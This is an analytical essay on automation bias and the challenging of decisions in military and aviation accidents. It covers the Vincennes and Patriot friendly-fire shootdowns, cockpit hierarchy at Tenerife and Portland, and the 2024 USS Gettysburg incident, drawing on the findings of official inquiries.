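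Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the navy, writes that Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, also judged the aircraft to be an airliner. It was climbing gradually, gave off no F-14 radar signals, and did not react when Sides aimed a missile radar at it, though a fighter probably would have. Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than he had.

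Carlson gave Fogarty's team a narrower account. He said he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of how far from his own ship it would pass, and had turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. A captain who thinks an aircraft poses no danger to his ship has less reason to use a busy radio circuit than one who thinks another ship is about to shoot down an airliner. In either case, Vincennes had just taken tactical control of Sides, so contacting Vincennes would have meant correcting the ship in charge.

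Cymek's inspectors checked less when they followed a highly reliable colleague. The crew of Sides did check, and reached a better answer than Vincennes even after hearing the aircraft called an F-14, but trust in the better-equipped ship kept that answer from helping. Sides was close to an ideal second reviewer because it had its own radar and crew, but no rule required it to report what it saw. If every nearby ship had to radio an aircraft's altitude and likely identity before anyone fired, a captain would not have to decide whether his doubts were worth mentioning. The report would have to be very short to help with a decision that took less than four minutes.

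### Where the false descent came from

Fogarty could not reconcile the crew's memories with the recordings, so he asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the difference. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously fit incoming data to a story they already expect. On this account, the information coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and expected it to descend to attack. The stress of combat and his concentration on one task made it harder for him to notice that the display showed a climb.

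The theory explains why so many of the errors pointed the same way. If the crew had been misreading numbers at random, some mistakes should have made the aircraft look harmless. The theory also fits how they treated evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because of the absence of radar signals. Yet Fogarty lists the same absence among the main grounds for the decision to fire, explaining that F-14s can fly with their radar off. When people can reinterpret contrary evidence to fit a belief, one more reading is unlikely to correct it.

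The theory is still an interpretation made after the event. The medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". The theory also fits almost any false report that agrees with what people believed, and it does not explain where the particular numbers came from.

Fogarty offered a simpler explanation for the numbers. In the excitement, the information coordinator could have misread the distance as the altitude, or he could have called out distances that others took for altitudes. As the aircraft approached, its distance fell from 15 miles to nine while its altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet. Anyone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have thought it was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile. Crist attributes the same rate of descent to the coordinator's reports, and the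 coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. This match is not proof, because people tend to remember round numbers, but no other explanation fits his figures as well.

Rogers blamed a mix-up over track numbers. Each aircraft on the ships' shared picture had a four-digit number. Vincennes first numbered Flight 655 as 4474, and Sides reported it as 4131. The software correctly merged the two tracks under 4131 but didn't alert the crew to the change. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then sent Vincennes details of another aircraft numbered 4474, an American attack jet about 110 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

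Rogers told Dotterway in interviews that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed in the old number and gave him the details of the American jet, which was descending at 459 knots. Cox presents much the same story as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats it as one possible explanation.

Fogarty's rejection of a "track crossover" does not rule out Rogers's claim that the crew used an old track number after it had passed to another aircraft. Fogarty meant that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131 at the same time on the data link. The crew could still have used the old number, 4474, even if 4131 always referred to Flight 655. Fogarty's own timeline shows the necessary steps: the change from 4474 to 4131, the message from HMS Manchester, and an operator on Vincennes calling up the second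 aircraft numbered 4474 for five seconds at 10:22.

The best evidence for Rogers's explanation is that two people on Vincennes later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14. Flight 655 never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, but the American jet was flying at 448 knots when the operator looked it up.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was the whole explanation. The console would also have shown that the second aircraft was friendly and 110 miles away, so the operator would have had to overlook both. The five-second lookup came more than a minute before the information coordinator's reports of a descent, which he remembered giving mile by mile. Rogers's own account is the only evidence that he asked about 4474.

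Dotterway compared 18 altitudes that witnesses remembered with the ship's records. The gap tended to widen as the aircraft approached, reaching as much as 7,000 feet. She took this as support for a second aircraft being present, and thought stress had mattered less than Fogarty believed. But memories of the falling airliner would also create large gaps near the end, and her comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

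Poor displays made all of these mistakes harder to catch. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude, so they had to look down at a small read-out. It gave only the current altitude, so the crew had to compare readings over time to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. Fogarty wanted them to show altitude, and asked the navy to find a way to make the query gate follow the selected aircraft. These changes would have addressed both the false code and the false descent without requiring anyone to become more sceptical under fire.

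The explanations are compatible because they deal with different steps. The false descent could have come from confusing distance with altitude, and the false high speed from using the old track number. The displays let both errors go unnoticed, and the crew had no reason to look again because they expected an F-14. Fogarty's evidence is strongest for the roles of the displays and the expectation. The evidence for the source of the false numbers is only a plausible match between what people remembered and what some display could have shown them.

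### The case against the official account

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action, although the Los Angeles Times reported that his panel had proposed a letter of censure for the air adviser. The letter would not have gone into the officer's personnel file, but Carlucci dropped it because the publicity would have made it a punishment anyway. The decision to take no action surprised many naval officers. Crowe and Carlucci mostly blamed Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

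Critics begin the story earlier, with Rogers's decision to pursue the boats. According to Cox, Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Rogers handled the ship aggressively. That morning he moved it 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior overruled him. He turned back toward the boats after the helicopter reported gunfire, which Cox thinks was probably a warning burst. Vincennes then entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The admiral who gave permission to fire on the boats did not know where the ship was.

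The Pentagon removed the ship's entry into Iranian waters from the first version of the report it released. Crowe told reporters the ship had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong. Cox also describes film from a camera team on board that shows the crew confused, cheering and shouting. He writes that other officers, including captains of nearby ships who had correctly identified the airliner, believed Rogers had created his own predicament.

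In the official defence, Fogarty and Crowe treated the gunfight and the lack of time as conditions that Rogers had to cope with. If he could have avoided the fight, as the critics argue, he was partly responsible for the conditions in which his crew made their mistakes. A navy that accepted this argument would review when captains may pursue small boats, as well as studying stress and displays. The critics have a strong case about how the crew got into the fight, but the ship's location does not explain why people with correct altitudes on their consoles reported a descent.

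Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned in 1988 that the navy should not treat such a fast and confused encounter as exceptional. The navy later funded research on how crews make decisions under stress, but in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter.

### Fixation and fresh observers

Simulators give a better idea of how often crews hold on to a wrong diagnosis than a single disaster does, because investigators study a disaster only after the crew has failed. In 1984, David Woods, who studied how people run complex systems, published an analysis of 99 simulator runs in which 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews faced eight kinds of emergency.

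Woods separated two kinds of error. In one, the crew understood the plant's state but carried out an action wrongly, and crews noticed about half of these errors themselves. In the other, the crew misjudged the plant's state, and only someone who came to the problem from outside corrected the misdiagnosis. Woods said the usual cause was fixation, which means keeping a first diagnosis while evidence against it accumulates.

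A person who turns the wrong valve often sees at once that the result is not what they intended, but a person with the wrong diagnosis judges each new reading by that diagnosis, as the crew of Vincennes did with the missing radar signals. Working as a team does not solve this problem if everyone accepted the diagnosis at the start.

The simulations are good evidence that crews struggle to correct a shared misdiagnosis. They are weaker evidence about how often a newcomer would correct it, because they did not compare crews with and without a fresh observer. Some newcomers will accept the crew's mistaken diagnosis, and others will reject a correct one. Nuclear operators may also have more time to bring somebody in than Rogers had.

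Two sources came close to giving Vincennes a fresh view of the aircraft. The officer who suggested it was commercial was in the same room but noticed the climb, and the crew of Sides had their own radar. Neither changed the outcome, so somebody also has to ask for the fresh view, and the way they ask affects how independent the answer is. An officer who hears "Is that F-14 still descending?" starts from the crew's belief that the aircraft is a descending F-14. If the captain asks only for the aircraft's altitude now and ten seconds ago, the officer has to read two numbers. On Vincennes, the earlier altitude would have been lower because the aircraft was climbing.

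## How Patriot crews learned to trust their system without question

Fifteen years after the crew of the Vincennes overrode a machine that was right, American soldiers trusted Patriot, the army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, when it was wrong. Their training had taught them to expect its classifications to be correct.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died.

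### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the target's transponder by radio, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

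A Royal Air Force board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Its report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise generic threats, but not to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

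Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better because it comes from the investigation of this particular shot. The difference matters because a minute, unlike ten seconds, may be long enough to ask somebody else.

This crew had few people to ask because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had.

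Several technical failures also contributed. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the encrypted query, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

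The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shot, and that a delay probably would have too. The crew's trust in the system was therefore one of several causes. US Central Command emphasized the transponder more. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the procedures themselves could still have been flawed, and the British board listed the rules, the firing doctrine and the training among the contributory factors.

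### The F/A-18

After a Patriot unit shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they had units put their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from the battalion command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready.

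The director wanted only to ready the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready, and one did. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which detected the F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Standby had put a human decision between the classification and the launch. This safeguard failed because the director either did not know or had forgotten that no other decision would follow before the launch. Misplaced trust in the classification led the crew to prepare to fire, but they fired because of a misunderstanding about what the order would do.

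The director also seemed to have confirmation. Two batteries had each reported an incoming missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If the same interference had misled both radars, the second report added little evidence that the missile was real.

An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

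### What the 18% means

The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate the army considered unacceptable. This rate does not measure how often crews accepted the system's wrong classifications. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign, or more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The two losses amount to about one in 20,500 flights. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of engagements.

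Measuring over-reliance would require knowing how often the software misclassified friendly aircraft and how often crews noticed. The board's public summary gives neither number. Crews may have rejected many false classifications that never became news, or the software may have made very few.

### Hawley's causal account

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the US Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. He was worried about what he called crews' "absolute trust in automation", and wanted to know how the army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He and his colleagues read the classified inquiries, interviewed experts and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions that designers,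 trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The crews' unquestioning trust began with the system's design. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. Nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, busier airspace, where mistaking one object for another was much more likely.

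Tests later showed that Patriot did misclassify what it tracked. The army's software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the warnings never reached the crews' training or procedures. Developers assumed that crews would catch the errors, but did not test this assumption. It was a poor assumption because crews who had not heard about the weakness had little reason to look for it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the army treated the results as proof that the system was reliable. Critics soon disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Even a perfect record would have shown only that Patriot could destroy missiles, not that it could recognise friendly aircraft. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but because nobody died, they did little to weaken the army's confidence.

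The army then reduced its crews' experience and the amount of training they received. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the army acknowledged in a 2003 briefing that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. The army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills". Crews that performed the drills well passed their evaluations and believed they were ready for combat.

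Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that trainees recognise a drill scenario after about three uses and tailor their actions to it, so it stops teaching them anything. Experts the laboratory interviewed often compared the entry-level crew certificate to a learner's permit, because it showed only that a crew could handle situations in which everything was as it seemed.

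The army also put inexperienced people in the most important posts, which were in the van from which a crew fires and in the battalion command post. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long people trained for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
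| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

A soldier with eight or nine months' preparation has had little chance to see the system fail. However, Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer periods are right, and the Israeli figure includes time spent working in a unit.

This produced an organisational norm, which Hawley quotes as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He cautions against blaming the crews, who did what the army had taught them and whose automation bias was close to official policy.

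The evidence for the norm is strong. The British board described the training in almost the same words, though the two countries shared information during their investigations, so their accounts are not fully independent. The evidence that the norm caused the shootdowns is weaker. Hawley left the details of the incidents to the boards of inquiry, so he explains why crews in general were likely to accept a false classification, but not what these crews were thinking.

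In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the army about relying on the automatic mode. He recalls that a member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him it had "predicted everything that happened". Because the paper came before the shootdowns, his account is harder to dismiss as hindsight.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes accidents like these to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, using Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as cases. Hawley's chain also starts with design, so the two accounts overlap. They differ mainly in what to fix first. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, even with the same crew and training.

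### Why another crew member would not have helped

A third soldier in the van would have seen the same symbol, heard no reply to the same radio query, and learned on the same course that the symbol was right, and so would have made nearly all the same errors as everyone else. The Patriot crews agreed without pressure because nobody had given them a reason to doubt, so this was not groupthink in Janis's sense. Soldiers who had never met would probably have reached the same conclusion just as quickly.

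An extra person helps if they know something the others don't. Someone at battalion headquarters who could see that two Tornados were on their way home, or a soldier who had watched the software make this mistake before, might have questioned the classification.

To provide the wider view, the army later planned to move the decision to fire from the two people in the van to a larger team at the battalion command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis ship. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of this arrangement and new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so we can't tell from the test how a well-trained team would have done. But the result doesn't support the idea that a bigger team can make up for poor training.

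### The remedies and what became of them

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, applied the quickest remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the crews' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but weakened the defence against missiles, which often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

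The Defense Science Board and Hawley's team both wanted crews to have more control over engagements. The board also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events that nobody has told the crew to expect. Hawley and Mares warn that adding the events of 2003 to the old drills is not enough, because the next anomaly will be different.

Training should not simply make crews suspicious, because a crew that doubted every classification could let a real missile through. Hawley and colleagues suggest teaching crews when and why the system tends to be wrong, so that they check more carefully in those situations and act quickly in others. The researchers are not sure that even well-prepared crews could tell these situations apart in time.

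By 2017, the army had adopted some of this, by Hawley's account.

| Aim | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accept that the system can be wrong | The army accepted it |
| More human control over engagements | The army had added oversight of decisions to fire |
| Training with surprises | Courses included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to query classifications, mostly as additions to older courses |
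| More training | Not substantially longer |
| More experienced crews | Soldiers still left the job before becoming fully proficient |

In tests of later software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when something unexpected happened. This would be expected if crews had learned to recognise particular surprises without getting better at handling new ones. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. His assessment is almost ten years old, and the army may have changed its training since.

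### Patriot and Aegis compared

The navy runs a similar system, Aegis, differently, so comparing it with Patriot is a rough test of whether organisational culture explains the shootdowns. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes this comparison. Both systems can identify an object, rank it as a threat and fire at it without human input while people supervise. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

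If these habits determine which mistakes people make, army crews should tend to follow the machine when it is wrong, and navy crews should tend to override it when it is right. The shootdowns of 2003 and 1988 fit that prediction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the army was biased towards the system and the navy towards the human, and that neither approach is fail-safe.

The match is weaker than it first appears. One of their main pieces of evidence for the navy's scepticism is a training manual that warns sailors that the equipment for querying aircraft may malfunction. The manual dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes, so the warning may be a response to the accident rather than part of the culture that led to it. The same passage tells sailors to assume an aircraft is an enemy if it has not given the correct reply and time is short. A crew that followed this rule could have shot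 down the Tornado.

The Vincennes crew's mistake is better described as trusting colleagues' reports too much than as distrusting Aegis. It is not clear that they were sceptical of the system.

The two services also had different jobs. Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human judgement, so the army had a practical reason to prefer automatic mode. A navy crew with the same task might have made the same choice.

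In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, whose two aircrew survived. The cruiser's strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier and had just faced an attack by drones and missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The shootdown shows that the navy's way of working does not reliably protect friendly aircraft, but it does not settle whether the cultural explanation is right. It would count against that explanation if the crew had followed a wrong identification by the machine, and in favor of it if they had overridden a correct one.

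Three or four accidents are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of mission, equipment, stress and chance, especially when researchers chose the cases because they ended badly. Nobody has published a count of how often crews in either service correctly overruled their system or correctly followed it. A fairer test would give army and navy crews the same simulated tracks, some misclassified, and count how often they wrongly overruled the system and how often they wrongly followed it. Comparing American and Israeli Patriot crews the same way would be even more informative, because they use the same basic system but train for very different lengths of time.

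## How rank keeps team members from challenging a decision

The Patriot crews of 2003 had little reason to doubt their screens, but in other accidents a junior person noticed the problem and the senior person carried on anyway. A difference in rank can interfere with every step needed for a doubt to change what a team does. Somebody has to notice a discrepancy, judge it worth raising and say it clearly, and then the person in charge has to take it in and act differently.

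When a senior team member doesn't act on valid objections, as many errors can get through as when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that a captain and a junior officer each miss 30% of a machine's errors, independently of each other. If the captain acts on every objection, 9% of the errors get through. If only half of the junior officer's objections change the captain's decision, 19.5% get through, the same share as when two reviewers of equal standing have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Hiding the captain's view from the junior officer would not help here, because the two already check independently and the additional errors get through after the junior officer has objected.

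### Hints in the cockpit

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan American 747 collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain was among the Dutch airline's most senior instructors. When he first advanced the throttles, his copilot told him that they had no clearance, and he stopped. Shortly afterwards he began the take-off run, still without permission. His flight engineer had heard the Pan American crew promise to report when they left the runway, and he asked whether they were clear of it. The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody raised the matter again before the aircraft collided about 15 seconds later.

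Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such a mistake. If so, rank affected how much the engineer trusted his own doubt more than it affected his willingness to speak, since he had spoken twice. But he had asked a question, which the captain could settle with one word. A call to stop would have been harder to dismiss, though the engineer was not certain that the runway was blocked.

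On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. When he planned to circle for another 15 minutes, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel". The captain kept circling until the engines failed, and ten people died in the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had not responded properly to the fuel level or to his crew's remarks about it. It also found that the other two flight crew members had either not fully understood the danger or not got their concern across to him. The engineer's warning was clear, but he didn't say when the aircraft had to land.

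In a study of cockpit transcripts published in 1988, the linguist Charlotte Linde found that crew members softened their words more when speaking to a superior than to a subordinate, and that softened suggestions were more likely to fail. Doubt rather than deference may explain part of the second finding, since people also soften a suggestion when they are unsure of it.

### What the accident record shows

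In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990* (1994), the NTSB counted 302 crew errors in 37 accidents. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake, and 31 of the accidents (84%) included at least one such failure.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Captains and copilots usually take turns at the controls, so one would expect about half. If the pilots at these airlines shared the flying equally, an accident of this kind was about four times as likely when the captain was flying. The junior pilot then does the monitoring and has to correct a superior.

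Factors other than rank could also explain this. Captains often take over in bad weather or when equipment fails, which would put them at the controls in more accidents even if copilots challenged them freely. The NTSB also put failures to notice an error and failures to speak up in the same category, and investigators often cannot tell from a cockpit recording whether a copilot missed the error or saw it and kept quiet. The study also leaves out challenges that worked, because those flights landed safely.

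How well the pilots know each other may also matter. Of the accidents for which the NTSB knew how long the pilots had worked together, 73% happened on their first day as a crew. A copilot who has just met the captain may not yet know the captain's habits or how the captain takes criticism.

### Experiments with wrong orders

In a 1971 simulator study at a US airline, captains pretended to become incapacitated late in the approach without telling their copilots. In about a quarter of the runs, the aircraft hit the ground because the copilot did not take over in time. The study had no runs in which the copilot faltered instead, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from rank.

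Researchers have tested this more directly in hospitals. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported on 22 nurses working alone on their wards. A man they did not know telephoned, said he was a doctor and told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and the hospital did not allow orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses prepared the drug and were on their way to give it when a researcher stopped them.

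Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They used an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Several conditions had changed at once, and a decade had passed, so it is unclear which change mattered. But the comparison suggests that obedience depends heavily on whether juniors know enough to trust their own objection and have someone to ask.

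In a 2013 experiment by Sydor and colleagues, 49 trainee anaesthetists took part in a simulated emergency in which their consultant, a senior specialist, decided to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness. The researchers scripted the rest of the operating team to behave either hierarchically or informally. About six in ten trainees gave the blood in either kind of team, and the quality of their challenges did not differ significantly.

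In 2015, Friedman and colleagues varied a consultant's manner while thirty-four trainees faced an airway emergency in which the consultant made four clearly wrong decisions. The typical trainee's best challenge scored 3.0 on a six-point scale with a strict consultant and 3.5 with an open one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

These two experiments are good evidence that trainees challenge wrong decisions poorly, but weaker evidence that rank is the reason. The person in error was a consultant in every run, and trainees might also have struggled to stop a fellow trainee. The results suggest that a friendlier atmosphere for one session is not enough to get trainees to speak up, since everyone still knows who the consultant is.

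### What the crew of USS Gettysburg did not know

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second did no damage. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who led a different carrier group, oversaw the navy's investigation. The report runs to 152 pages, according to Air Force Times, and the navy blacked out many passages before releasing it in December 2025.

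According to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), the captain of Gettysburg also commanded air and missile defence for the whole carrier group. The group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The captain told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he raised his concern with his superiors. People on the cruiser later believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

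The identification system, which queries aircraft transponders, should have corrected them, as should Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The identification system had also failed repeatedly. The investigators' list of its faults, which TWZ quotes, includes out-of-date replies, encrypted replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the ship's computers did not match to the right track.

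A new watch took over in the combat information center while the fighters were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that these operators did not know about the identification fault. They saw the fighters as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the identification system and the data link were working.

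That belief affected how the crew interpreted a missing reply. Suppose a working system shows replies from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and an enemy missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, it is only about twice as likely. A crew that knew about such faults would have had to look for other evidence before firing.

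AP (2025) reports that the investigation largely faulted the sailors in the combat information center for poor training and for relying too much on technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* also describes too much trust in the accuracy of the ship's data. The error differed somewhat from that of the Patriot crews, who accepted a machine's false classification. Here, the operators' screens listed the fighters as unknown, and press accounts do not establish whether a person or the software then labelled them as missiles. The finding is still evidence against the idea that naval crews are habitually sceptical of their machines.

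Senior officers told reporters that the identification system's software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Repairs will make this particular mistake less likely. A cheaper safeguard would be for each departing watch to tell the next which identification systems have been failing, and for the displays to show the same warning.

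### Ninety-two seconds

The cruiser Gettysburg fired its second missile 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). In that time or soon afterwards, several people realised that the ship was firing at friendly aircraft. The carrier group's military lawyer saw symbols for friendly aircraft on a track that the crew had identified as a missile. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

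The admiral's staff could also have stopped the shooting. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay by the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer, explains that under the navy's "command by negation", a subordinate commander acts without asking, and the admiral, or a battle watch captain standing in for him, can overrule any action. The investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation also found the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

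Under command by negation, silence counts as permission. This lets a ship respond to a missile within seconds, but anyone with a doubt has to interrupt an action that is already under way. Requiring explicit permission, as the Air Force did with Patriot crews in 2003, is also dangerous because it slows every shot. The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and such a delay could have led to the loss of a ship.

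One challenge did work. WHRO reports that the cruiser was close to firing on a third fighter when someone aboard yelled "abort", and the attack stopped. "Abort" was an instruction that the captain could not mistake for a question. The challenge may also have worked because the evidence of a mistake was stronger by then.

Accounts of the second missile differ, which affects how quickly the ship's crew appear to have recognised their error. AP writes that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. The fighter's crew told investigators that they saw its motor burn out, and that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. They could not have known what command, if any, the ship had sent. If the cruiser did disable the missile, somebody had recognised the error within moments of launch. But the cruiser also nearly fired on a third fighter, which makes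 such early recognition harder to believe.

### Missing backup and the part played by rank

The crew failed to provide what the navy calls forceful backup. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at each station, should check one another's work and challenge mistakes, including those of a superior, until somebody corrects them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, a lack of cohesion across the carrier group, and too little training together.

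According to passages of the investigation printed in Task & Purpose, watchstanders across the group, not only on Gettysburg, "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They were trained and certified in forceful backup but did not use it. The investigators gave the captain most of the blame and called his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" (a poor grasp of what was happening around him) and that his team could not help him regain it.

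Like the NTSB's category, "lack of forceful backup" covers both people who noticed nothing and people who noticed a problem but did not press the point, so the quoted findings do not establish that the sailors were afraid to contradict their captain. An operator who believes that the identification system works and that every friendly aircraft has landed has no doubts to suppress. Fatigue could also explain the lack of backup, since some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

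Another explanation is that the crews had little experience working together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had rejoined it on 18 December. A group official told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days, because the crews had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. People who have rarely worked together may not know whose silence is worrying, or whom to call. The investigators also criticised "informality" in communication, which makes it harder to tell an urgent correction from a passing remark.

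Eyer's essay offers the best evidence that people had the right answer but could not communicate it, though the evidence is second-hand. He wrote the essay before the investigation came out, relying on unnamed people who knew about the events. In his account, an operator on the cruiser received a friendly reply from the fighter before it was shot at. The ship then shut down part of its radar so that a helicopter could land safely. When the radar picked up the fighter again, the crew identified it as a missile, and the operator did not stop them. A second operator recognised the fighter from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but Eyer writes that she was neither persistent nor forceful enough to be heard over the noise.

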